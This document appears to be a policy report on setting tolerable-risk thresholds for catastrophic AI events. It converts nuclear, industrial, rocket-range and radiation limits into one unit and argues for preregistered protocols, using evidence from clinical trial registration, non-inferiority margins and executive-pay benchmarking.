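Natural background risks have the advantage that nobody invented them to help or hurt an industry. HSE puts the annual risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100, which makes 1 in a million look tiny. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger does not justify an avoidable one. The limit also depends on the hazard chosen, since ordinary mortality gives a very lenient limit and asteroids give a strict one. One compromise is to cap the added risk at a small fixed share of an existing risk. Under the NRC safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents.

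Wartime decisions are among the few cases in which people knowingly weighed a danger to the whole world. HSE says that tolerable risk may differ between peace and war. People who see AI development as an arms race will find these precedents relevant, while others will object that leaders decided in secret and that people can use fear of an enemy to excuse almost anything. Including wartime precedents usually loosens the limit, although Compton's reported figure is stricter than most industrial ones. A protocol could admit these precedents only if a government, not the developer, has declared a comparable emergency.

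Risks that consenting crews accept show what informed people think an activity is worth, but the public has not volunteered for AI. Including these risks unchanged makes the limit much looser. The Dutch method corrects for consent by multiplying a baseline of 1 in 10,000 a year by a factor that ranges from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for living near a factory. On that scale, the acceptable risk for a factory's unwilling neighbours is 10,000 times lower than for climbers. Writers who use astronauts or climbers as precedents could apply such a factor, provided they fix it in advance.

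It's also unclear what to do with risks that exist only because nobody regulated them. The argument for including them is that we can infer what society accepts from accident statistics, and that official limits cover only part of ordinary life. Regulation also doesn't track danger closely. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government began licensing adventure activities, although these activities had a low historical death rate. But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't stop it, and including such risks tends to loosen the limit. One compromise is to include an unregulated risk only if a public body examined it and chose to leave it alone.

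### Step 4: The severity scaling rule

Most official limits concern accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths, so the writers need a rule for larger ones. Engineers write the limit as

F(n) ≤ C/n^α

where F(n) is the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people, C is the limit for a single death, and α determines how quickly the limit tightens. If α is 1, ten times as many deaths requires a probability ten times lower, which is the rule Kent used. If α is 2, as in the Dutch limits, the probability must be a hundred times lower. The American advisory committee proposed a mild penalty of 1.2 for early deaths.

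HSE's limit for 50 deaths, converted to 5,000 deaths, shows the effect.

| Value of α | Treatment of large accidents | Limit for 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every death counts equally | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 1.2 | slightly stricter | about 1 in 1.3 million a year |
| 2 | much stricter | 1 in 50 million a year |

Supporters of α = 1 argue that a death is equally bad whether it happens alone or with a thousand others. Supporters of α = 2 reply that the public fears one explosion that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and that a society may not recover from a large enough disaster. But money spent on preventing one big accident might have saved more people if it had been spent on preventing small ones.

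Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to all limits of this form because these limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. They prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents. A protocol based on their method would still have to fix how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, the type of chart can also affect the evaluation, and the US Bureau of Reclamation uses a different chart to judge dams than most such regulators do.

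### Step 5: How to combine the results

Dutch flood engineers calculate separate limits for individual risk, societal risk and economic loss, then apply the strictest, which satisfies all three. If a protocol treats precedents the same way, a single extreme one decides the answer, and critics can tighten the limit by adding stricter ones. Using the loosest limit instead lets defenders relax it in the same way. A single extreme precedent has little effect on the median, but someone can shift it by listing several near-copies of a favourite precedent.

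Reporting the full range of precedents hides the least, but the range may be so wide that most AI risk estimates fall within it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which official limits on the annual probability of 1,000 deaths run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Writers who want to discard outliers, as Solomon and Nelson did by judgement, should state in advance how far a precedent must be from the others before it is excluded.

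### Step 6: What follows from the comparison

The British approach already attaches a consequence to each region of risk. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, an operator whose site poses an intolerable risk must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In the lowest region, following current codes and good practice may be enough.

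An AI protocol could use the same structure. If the estimate is above the whole spread, the developer does not release the model, and if it is below, the developer proceeds with its normal safeguards. Inside the spread, respectable precedents support different decisions, and a developer will be tempted to treat that as permission to release. The protocol should therefore name who decides and what further evidence they need. HSE allows "exceptional reasons" for keeping an otherwise unacceptable activity. A protocol with a similar clause needs to list those reasons, or developers will be able to use the clause to avoid the limit.

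The writers also choose whether to compare the best estimate or an upper bound, which is stricter. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle a decision alone, and suggest that crossing a threshold could instead oblige a company to notify its board or regulator. This weakens the rule but reduces the reward for an artificially low estimate. Some AI risks may be impossible to estimate credibly. Counting a missing estimate as a failure is strict, but ignoring it would reward developers for not measuring the risk.

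### Step 7: The dated copy and the record of changes

A developer can hold the dated copy itself, which is quick and protects confidential plans, but outsiders then have to trust the developer about the date. A copy held by a regulator or an independent registry is more credible. Medical researchers register their trial plans in a similar way. Publishing the protocol also lets critics find errors before the result is known.

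Every protocol for AI will need some changes. Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension between fixing objectives early and revising them as systems change, which is especially strong for the most advanced AI. They recommend recording the assumptions behind a risk register, the list in which an organisation tracks its risks, and keeping every version. Protocol writers can do the same. For each change, they should record the date, the reason and which estimates they had seen, and the developer should report the result both with and without the change.

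The protocol also needs to date the version of each precedent it uses. Koessler and colleagues describe the American societal risk goal as covering people within 50 miles of a reactor, but that radius comes from the NRC's 1983 policy, which was replaced in 1986. HSE's framework has been more stable. In 2025 HSE said it was republishing the principles online and did not intend to change them.

### A sample protocol

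Suppose a developer asks what yearly probability is tolerable for an AI-caused event that kills one million people. Its protocol might read as follows.

1. The developer will use this protocol to decide whether to release each new model. The harm is any event, anywhere, that kills at least one million people within two years of its start and would not have happened without one of the developer's models.
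2. The unit is the yearly probability of such an event from all the developer's models together.
3. A criterion qualifies only if a public body published it before the date of this protocol, it gives a yearly limit for accidents that kill a stated number of people, and it protects people who did not consent to the risk. Where the body published two limits, the developer will use the one above which the body rejects the risk. The table below contains the full list.
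4. The developer will use the body's own formula to convert the limit to one million deaths. Where the table gives no formula, it will use α = 1 and then repeat the conversion with α = 2.
5. The developer will publish every converted limit, including the lowest and highest, and will not average or discard any.
6. The developer will compare these limits with the 95% upper bound on its own risk. Above the highest limit, it will not release the model. Below the lowest, it may release the model with its usual safeguards. In between, it will release the model only if an independent panel, named in an appendix to this protocol, agrees and publishes its reasons. If nobody can calculate a credible bound, the developer will not release the model.
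7. The national AI safety institute will hold the dated copy. The developer declares that its staff have not yet estimated this risk, and lists the published estimates they have seen. It will publish any later change with a date and a reason, and report the result with and without it.

| Public body | Activity | Limit per year | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE (UK) | one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 for 50 or more deaths | none |
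| Health and Safety Commission (UK) | transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths | none |
| Dutch authorities | one hazardous installation, nuclear or not | 10⁻³/n² for n or more deaths | α = 2 |
| Federal Office for the Environment (Switzerland) | fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion for 1,000 deaths | none |

Some of these rules favour the developer. For example, both the Swiss office and the British commission also have a limit 100 times lower, below which they consider the risk acceptable, but the sample leaves it out. Other rules, such as excluding individual limits and using an upper bound, work against the developer. The American nuclear goals don't qualify because they apply to the risk to people living near a plant, not to accidents of a given size.

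A real protocol would need a wider search. TU Delft mentions similar limits for dams in the United States and Canada and for chemical hazards in Hong Kong, and leaving out any that meet the inclusion rule would itself be cherry-picking. The developer should also check the Swiss figure and the British transport figure in the original documents, because Koessler and colleagues took them from a survey. The extrapolation is the weakest part of the sample, because these bodies were regulating factories, tunnels and lorries, not events that kill a million people.

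### How a protocol fails

A vague inclusion rule lets the writers choose precedents after they know the risk estimate. For example, "risks accepted in comparable safety-critical industries" could admit NASA's 1 in 270, the refinery's 1 in 10,000 and the strictest nuclear goal. The writers could test a rule by having two people apply it separately and checking whether their lists match.

A precise rule can still be one-sided. A developer's staff could complete all seven steps using only risks that volunteers accept, while the developer's critics could use only official limits with α = 2. Both documents would be clear, dated and public, but each side would have settled the answer in advance by its choice of precedents. Caputo and colleagues argue that public deliberation and governments, not companies, should determine how much risk society accepts.

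Even a protocol signed a week before release can be too late. Caputo and colleagues expect developers to forecast a model's capabilities and assign it a provisional risk level before the main training run begins. If the developer's staff have already made such a forecast, they can choose precedents that the model will pass. The safe deadline for signing is therefore before the first internal estimate, including any informal one.

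Writing the protocol before the estimate is known stops its writers from adjusting the rules to fit their own model's result, but they will still have beliefs about the risk. Anyone who already believes the 5% to 10% chance of extinction from the 2023 expert survey can predict that AI will fail almost any list of official limits, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible can be just as confident that it will pass.

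## Whether registering or disclosing comparisons in advance works

Nobody appears to have tested whether registering or disclosing comparisons in advance changes decisions about AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers also choose among many defensible analyses and often want a particular result. Many now register their plans, which means that before reporting results they deposit a dated description of what they will measure.

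### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measurement a trial is designed to test, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before their results were published.

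Without a registered plan, researchers can measure a dozen outcomes and present the most successful one as the one they set out to test. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If investigators could have made that measure the primary outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their actual primary outcome. That is close to the 57% that reported a success in the earlier period.

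Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the fall. Other things also changed around 2000, and they could rule out only some of them. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% compared the treatment with a placebo, up from 60% before. Companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and industry support should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running its trials.

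Another weakness is that investigators must have registered about half of the later trials partway through. Congress passed the law that created the registry in 1997, and 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before that year. For those 12, the comparison concerns a public record made before publication, not before the trial began. The 8% figure may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, reports that 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

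### Psychology papers accepted before the results

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the study plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

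The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is hard to believe unless psychologists almost never test a wrong idea, so some selection must be occurring. But we can't tell from the gap between the two formats how much of that selection registration removed. Researchers may prefer the new format for risky ideas or for repeating experiments they already doubt, and such studies would fail more often under any rules. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence that the format works as intended, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers.

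Registered reports also stop both researchers from searching for a successful analysis and journals from rejecting a paper because its result is dull. A protocol for AI risk would do only the first. A developer whose model failed the comparison could still withhold the result, although a published protocol would let outsiders notice that it was missing.

### Plans that nobody checks

Registration does little if researchers can ignore their plans, and in medicine they often have. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) took every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared its report with the plan from before the trial began. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that the report did not disclose. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without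 saying that these were new.

The 87% figure counts small departures along with large ones. By a stricter measure, 13 of the 67 trials left at least one planned primary outcome entirely unreported. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives or ask whether the changes misled anyone. They also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier audits, where the typical audit found primary outcome discrepancies in 31% of trials. Eight of those audits examined the effect of the changes, and in half the trials the switch favoured a statistically significant result.

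All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested, contrary to the standard, that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected.

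The standard allows researchers to change a plan openly. Goldacre and colleagues added two measures to their own study after it had started, and said so. The failure in 2015 was in the checking. The team needed between one and seven hours to compare each trial with its plan. A protocol for AI risk would be quicker to check, because it might contain a few pages of precedents and one decision rule, but someone other than the developer would still have to check it and be able to publish the findings.

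### The precedents are already public

The strongest objection to registering precedents is that registration works by making analysts commit before they know the result, and here the results seem to be public already. Anyone can look up NASA's 1 in 270 or the refinery's 1 in 10,000. A developer who wants a loose threshold knows which precedents will provide one, so a dated document would only record a biased choice.

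Registering comparisons in advance can work even when the precedents are public, as long as the developer does not yet know its AI risk estimate. Suppose four precedents, converted to the same unit, give yearly limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A developer that knows its own estimate is 1 in 20,000 can reject the loosest limit as irresponsible, adopt 1 in 10,000, and pass while looking cautious. A developer that doesn't know its estimate must either take the loosest limit, which critics will notice, or choose a stricter one and risk failing. The protocol still needs strict rules for which precedents to include, because a developer that doesn't mind looking self-serving could take the loosest limit anyway.

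### How drug regulators fix a margin

Drug regulators already use public evidence to set a limit on a trial's result before anyone has seen that result. When a good treatment for a deadly illness exists, doctors cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they test a new drug against the old one. This kind of test, called a non-inferiority trial, aims to show that the new drug is worse than the old one by no more than a stated amount, called the margin.

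The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the method in its nonbinding guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers cautiously estimate M1, the old drug's whole benefit over a placebo, from past trials. They then use judgement to choose M2, the largest loss of that benefit that would be clinically acceptable. They fix both before the new trial.

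One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Its maker tested it against an older drug, streptokinase. In past trials, streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.1 points, became M1. Reteplase had to preserve at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial had to show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate on reteplase was less than 1.05 points higher than on streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

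Suppose instead that the trial had only ruled out an increase in the death rate of more than 1.2 points. The drug would fail under the agreed margin, but someone who chose the margin afterwards could make it pass in more than one way.

| How the margin is chosen | Margin | Result of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cautious estimate, 2.1 | 1.05 points | fails |
| Half of the best estimate, 2.6 | 1.3 points | passes |
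| 60% of the cautious estimate | 1.26 points | passes |

All three rows use the same past trials, which everyone could read beforehand, so the only protection against cherry-picking is choosing a row before the new deaths are counted.

Analysts could also bias the margin by leaving out past trials. The largest placebo trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no benefit, although the other trials favoured the drug. Omitting that trial would make aspirin look more effective and so allow a wider margin. The FDA therefore recommends using all relevant past trials, to avoid "any potential for prejudice in selecting" among them. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency asks companies to search for past trials systematically, explain their selection criteria and list the chosen trials in the protocol. Any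 later change to the margin is "strongly discouraged", because a company can hardly prove that the new data did not prompt it.

The FDA may accept a larger loss of effect if the new drug proves to have an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. By contrast, EMA's draft does not let a company widen the margin at the planning stage because of advantages it only expects, although regulators can weigh them once the trial has demonstrated them. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not justify a looser risk threshold by arguing that its model might cure diseases.

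M2 is still not objective. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, commented on an earlier draft of the FDA guidance that the choice of M2 is "subjective" and often poorly understood. It wanted the FDA to require only M1. Practical limits also influence the choice. The FDA acknowledges that heart trials seldom require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's benefit, because a stricter margin would usually make the trial impossibly large. AI developers could similarly be tempted to set the tolerance at whatever level their tests can demonstrate.

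### Where the parallel breaks

A drug company may have early results, but nobody can know the death rate in a large trial until the patients have been treated. An AI developer may already have a rough estimate of its system's risk, and can adjust it later because much of it is judgement. If the threshold is fixed at 1 in 100,000 and the first estimate is 1 in 50,000, a few more optimistic assumptions will bring the estimate down to the threshold. Fixing the threshold first can therefore shift the developer's temptation from choosing a favourable precedent to adjusting the estimate, unless the protocol also fixes how to make the estimate or gives the job to someone else.

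Missed doses and poor measurements tend to make two drugs look alike, so a badly run non-inferiority trial is more likely to pass. Weak tests of an AI system similarly find fewer dangers. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counted 17 non-inferiority trials, of which 15 succeeded. Companies may run such trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success, but the high pass rate also shows how much the result can depend on the margin and the quality of the trial.

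AI developers also release systems in series, and the estimate for one model is a good guide to the next. A developer that writes a new protocol for each release therefore writes only the first without a good idea of the result. It could instead sign a protocol that covers several years of releases and delays any loosening until after the next two models. Drug regulators face a related problem. If each new drug only has to keep half the benefit of the previous one, the guaranteed benefit after three generations is an eighth of the original. The FDA reduces this danger by preferring to compare new drugs with an old one whose effect is known from placebo trials. A developer can similarly compare every model with the original precedents instead of with its own last model.

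The parallel is weakest where past evidence is applied to the new case. A non-inferiority trial assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in past trials. That assumption began to fail even for streptokinase. Death rates among untreated heart patients were falling, so the drug's benefit in percentage points was probably shrinking, and a margin of 1.05 points would have become too wide. The FDA switched to relative margins for later drugs of this kind. It warns that if a disease's definition or treatment has changed substantially, a non-inferiority trial may not be justified at all.

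A protocol can settle in advance which precedents count without showing that any of them applies to AI. Refineries and dams differ from AI far more than heart patients of one decade differ from those of the next. Even if a precedent is meant only to show how much danger people accept, and this need not change with the technology, what people accept also depends on consent and benefit.

### Disclosure without commitment

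A weaker safeguard is to let developers choose precedents freely but make them publish the list. Boards of American companies often justify a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at similar companies, or peers, and since 2006 the companies have had to disclose which peers they used. A board that picks high-paying peers can award a large sum and describe it as average.

Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, and Bizjak, Lemmon and Nguyen (2011) studied how companies chose these peers. Both teams found that companies were more likely to choose another company if its pay was high, even after allowing for industry, size and other signs that the two competed for the same managers.

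The US Securities and Exchange Commission issued its disclosure rule in August 2006. Most boards had picked that year's peers by March, before they knew they would have to name them, so the first published lists mostly show what boards had done in private. In *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* (2012), Faulkender and Yang compared those lists with the next three years' lists for 763 large and medium-sized companies outside finance. For each company, they modelled which other firms in two stock indexes it chose as peers and which it passed over.

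Across the four years, a company of similar size in another industry had a 5.85% chance of being chosen as a peer, which rose to 7.84% if its chief executive's pay was one standard deviation higher. The link between pay and selection did not weaken after the rule, and its coefficient rose from 0.128 in 2006 to 0.179 in 2009. Over the same period, boards added better-paid peers and dropped worse-paid ones. Total pay at the median peer rose by about $503,000 on average, while average pay across the two indexes fell by about $459,000.

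The share of chosen peers with sales between half and double the company's own rose from about 50% in 2006 to about 54% in 2009. Anyone who checked only whether the peers looked comparable would have seen progress while the bias in pay got worse. AI developers could likewise replace odd-looking precedents with respectable industrial ones that are just as lenient.

Faulkender and Yang suggest that publication may have shown boards what others were doing without penalty, and note that nobody enforced unbiased choices. Companies whose shareholders had complained about pay made more biased choices than others, both before and after the rule. The bias did not grow at companies with large institutional investors, such as pension funds, which have the means and the motive to monitor a board.

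The study may overstate the later rise, because regulators had proposed the rule in January 2006 and some boards may have chosen that year's peers more cautiously than usual. The rule also applied to every company in the sample at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it, including during the financial crisis that followed.

Other economists doubt that there was much bias to remove. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi, and separately Cadman and Carter, argue that the choice of peers is consistent with an ordinary market for managers. On this view, a board that picks highly paid peers may be rewarding a chief executive for talent that data on company size and industry don't capture. Faulkender and Yang found no evidence that companies with more biased lists later earned better returns for shareholders. That counts against the talent explanation but does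 not refute it, because the extra pay may have offset what shareholders gained from the talent. The same doubt would arise over AI, since a developer that cites a lenient precedent may sincerely believe it is the closest match.

Even a few biased comparisons can affect other companies. The sociologist DiPrete (2019) points out that when one company overpays its chief executive, other companies use that executive as a comparison in setting pay, which raises pay there too. If AI developers could cite each other's thresholds as precedents, one lenient company could loosen the standard for all of them.

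Evidence from China is more encouraging. According to *The Effect of Compensation Disclosure on Compensation Benchmarking*, after China amended its disclosure rules in 2005, executives who earned more than their industry's average received much smaller rises. The benchmark there was the average for the whole industry, which a single board controls much less than a list of peers it picks itself.

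## Using several precedents and reporting the spread

A developer that has signed the sample protocol next converts each limit on its list to a yearly probability of an event that kills a million people. For example, the British limit on transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths. A million deaths is 1,000 times as many, so the limit becomes 1 in 10 million a year (10⁻⁷) if it tightens in proportion to deaths (α = 1), or 1 in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰) if it tightens with their square (α = 2).

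| Limit in the sample protocol | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous substances | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| HSE, one major industrial site | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Swiss installations and tunnels | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Dutch hazardous installations | the formula sets α = 2 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The converted limits run from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a factor of 100 million. Under the protocol's decision rule, a release is blocked if its risk is above 10⁻⁷ a year and allowed if its risk is below 10⁻¹⁵. An independent panel decides everything in between, so it would handle both a risk of 10⁻⁹ a year and one 10,000 times smaller.

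The Swiss and Dutch limits are identical with α = 2, and they already agree at 1,000 deaths, where both are 1 in a billion a year. That could be a coincidence, or one government could have copied the other. We can't tell which from the table, but the answer affects how much weight two matching numbers deserve.

### Four official limits in one unit

The sample protocol includes only limits for accidents of a stated size. People who argue about AI also cite other kinds of limit, and these differ from one another even more. The next calculation uses four of these: the American nuclear safety goal, HSE's limit for an industrial site, the American limit for rocket launches, and the British radiation policy that Kent applied to the collider.

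The nuclear goal caps the risk that a reactor adds to each neighbour at 0.1% of the background risk of accidental death. Analysts usually put that background risk at about 5 in 10,000 a year, a round figure from American accident rates of several decades ago, so the limit for one person is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If everyone in the world is equally exposed, an event that kills a million people has a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing any given person. The limit for such an event is therefore 8,000 times higher, at 4 × 10⁻³ a year, or once in 250 years.

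HSE's limit is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more. A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50. Dividing the limit by 20,000 once gives 10⁻⁸ a year, and dividing it twice gives 5 × 10⁻¹³ a year.

For rockets, the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) limits the risk to the public to 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per mission. The council represents the military and NASA sites where the United States tests missiles and launches rockets. A casualty is a death or serious injury, and the expected number is the average over many repetitions of a mission. A million deaths means at least a million casualties, so the probability of an event that kills a million people can be at most 10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁶, or 10⁻¹⁰ per mission. If a mission corresponds to one AI model release, and the developer releases one model a year, the limit is also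 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

The radiation limit is 10⁻⁶ a year for an accident that kills about five people, a death toll Kent assumed. A million deaths is 200,000 times as many, so dividing the limit by 200,000 gives 5 × 10⁻¹² a year.

| Limit | As published | For a million deaths, per year | An AI risk of 10⁻⁹ a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety goal | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person, per year | 4 × 10⁻³ | passes by a factor of 4 million |
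| HSE with α = 1 | 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths | 10⁻⁸ | passes by a factor of 10 |
| US test ranges | 10⁻⁴ casualties per mission | 10⁻¹⁰ | fails by a factor of 10 |
| UK radiation policy | 10⁻⁶ a year for about 5 deaths | 5 × 10⁻¹² | fails by a factor of 200 |
| HSE with α = 2 | 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | fails by a factor of 2,000 |

A developer with a risk estimate of 10⁻⁹ could announce that its model is 4 million times safer than American nuclear policy requires. A critic could reply, with equally correct arithmetic, that the model is 2,000 times too dangerous by a British industrial standard.

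Many people estimate the risk from AI to be far higher than 10⁻⁹. A 5% risk over twenty years, or about 1 in 390 a year, is about 250,000 times even the looser version of HSE's limit, but it still meets the nuclear goal.

The verdicts also depend on which kind of estimate the developer uses. The test ranges compare a best estimate with their limit, while the sample protocol uses a 95% upper bound. For one launch the council worked through, the first calculation gave 11 expected casualties per million missions. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs raised the average to 19, and an upper bound would have been higher still. A developer that compares its upper bound with the launch limit therefore applies a stricter standard than a rocket has to meet.

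### Where the ten orders of magnitude come from

The loosest limit in the table is 8 billion times the strictest, a range of almost ten orders of magnitude. The nuclear goal accounts for more than half of that range on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying each limit by a million gives the average number of deaths it allows each year, which is 4,000 for the nuclear goal, 0.01 for HSE's limit with α = 1, and 0.0001 for the launch limit.

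American nuclear regulators are not much more tolerant of deaths than Britain's HSE. Their limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person a year converts to 4,000 deaths a year only because the conversion applies it to all 8 billion people, as if everyone lived near the reactor. If 10,000 people live near a reactor, the limit allows 0.005 deaths a year among them, which is half of HSE's figure.

Without the nuclear goal, the range shrinks to a factor of 20,000. Both ends come from HSE's limit, and the launch and radiation limits lie between them. The remaining disagreement is therefore as much about how to scale a limit up to a million deaths as about which industry to copy.

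The sample protocol already excludes individual limits, for good reason. But a developer or critic who drops the goal after seeing the table has chosen to remove the most lenient limit, and the other side could just as easily find a reason to remove the strictest one.

Ten orders of magnitude understates the spread, because the calculation applies α = 2 only to HSE's limit. Applying it to the radiation limit too gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ a year and widens the range to 14 orders of magnitude.

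### How officials adjust for large accidents

In its guidance on chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE treated the 50-death limit as one point on a line with α = 1, rather than using the square. It also noted that recent research had questioned explicit mathematical penalties for large accidents, and it preferred to guide decisions by the average number of deaths a year. So 10⁻⁸ is a better reading of British policy than 5 × 10⁻¹³, which comes from applying a Dutch rule to the British limit.

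Basing the British limit on average deaths would loosen it further. The guidance puts the upper boundary at 75,000, apparently meaning deaths per million years, or 0.075 deaths a year. Adding up the α = 1 line for accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths gives the same figure. If a single event that kills a million people accounted for all 0.075 deaths, its limit would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, 7.5 times the figure in the table.

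The test ranges do penalise large accidents. The council's previous edition, *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020), gives the formula

P(≥N) ≤ 10⁻⁴/N^1.5

where P(≥N) is the probability that a mission causes at least N casualties. A crash that could hurt 400 people on an airliner counts as 8,000 casualties, twenty times the real number. The formula was provisional in 2020, but the 2023 edition dropped that label.

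In a supplement to the 2020 edition, the Range Commanders Council explained that it chose an exponent of 1.5 after reviewing several governments' methods. Its rule falls between no penalty and the Dutch exponent of 2, which Santa Barbara County in California also uses for deaths. Switzerland, Norway and Sweden use an exponential rule for stores of explosives, in which N casualties count as N × 2^(N/5). The Swiss stop the exponential growth at 20 casualties and count each further casualty as 16.

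The table applies each of these rules to the launch limit of 10⁻⁴.

| Rule | 10 casualties count as | A million count as | Limit for a million, per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 1 million | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Swiss, for explosives | 40 | 16 million | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Test ranges, N^1.5 | 32 | 1 billion | 10⁻¹³ |
| Dutch, N² | 100 | 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Norwegian and Swedish, for explosives | 40 | a number with over 60,000 digits | effectively zero |

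The Swiss rule is slightly stricter than the test-range rule at ten casualties, but at a million casualties the test-range rule is about 60 times stricter. The Norwegian and Swedish rule would forbid any activity with any conceivable chance of killing a million people. These rules were written for accidents at ammunition stores and launch sites, and we can't infer from their similarity for small accidents how they compare at the scale of an AI catastrophe.

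Even the launch standard alone offers several limits to choose from. Besides the limit per mission and the formula for large accidents, the council has yearly limits of 0.003 expected casualties and 0.001 expected deaths. For an event that kills a million people, those limits correspond to yearly probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹. An AI risk of 10⁻⁹ a year is below the yearly limit for casualties and equal to the one for deaths, but it is 10 times the mission limit and 10,000 times the limit from the formula for large accidents.

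Ranges must meet the mission limit unless they obtain a waiver or show an equivalent level of safety, while the yearly limits and the large-accident formula are advisory. If a protocol cites "the American launch standard" as a precedent without naming the clause, its writers can choose among limits that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

### The limit from Canvey Island

A long list of precedents is only as informative as the judgements behind it. HSE's limit on societal risk rests on a single judgement by ministers that the risk at Canvey Island was "just tolerable". According to the withdrawn guidance, Britain had adopted no other such limit.

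If ministers had demanded further improvements at Canvey, the level they called just tolerable would have been lower, and the British limit would now be stricter. The limit therefore partly reflects what the operators on one stretch of the Thames could achieve. The ministers' decision did concern an actual population near actual plants, which makes it better evidence of tolerance than a round number that a committee found reasonable. But it is only one observation, and applying it to a million deaths means extrapolating to an accident 20,000 times larger.

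HSE also enforced the limit less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. Its policy under the guidance was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. If the risk to each individual was acceptable but the risk of a large accident was uncomfortably high, HSE looked to the operator to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. Bigger improvements could wait until the operator replaced old plant. The precedent therefore does not support critics who want the limit to block the release of an AI model, since exceeding it did not by itself force a chemical company to act.

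### How the test ranges justified their limits

In its supplement, the council uses several precedents at once, defending each limit with up to five kinds of argument: earlier limits at the ranges, limits set by other regulators, accident statistics, consistency among the council's own limits, and legal principles. The council considers its limits reasonable because at least three of these arguments support each one.

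The clearest example is the yearly limit of 0.001 expected deaths among the public, which the council describes as roughly "one death in a millennium". To support this limit, the council collected the levels at which other authorities consider a risk to a whole population obviously unacceptable.

| Authority | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.000002 |
| Dutch limit for established nuclear and chemical plants | 0.0011 |
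| Santa Barbara County, hazardous facilities | 0.0016 |
| British Ministry of Defence, explosives | 0.006 |
| Hong Kong, stores of hazardous materials | 0.007 |
| US decisions on cancer-causing substances | 10 |

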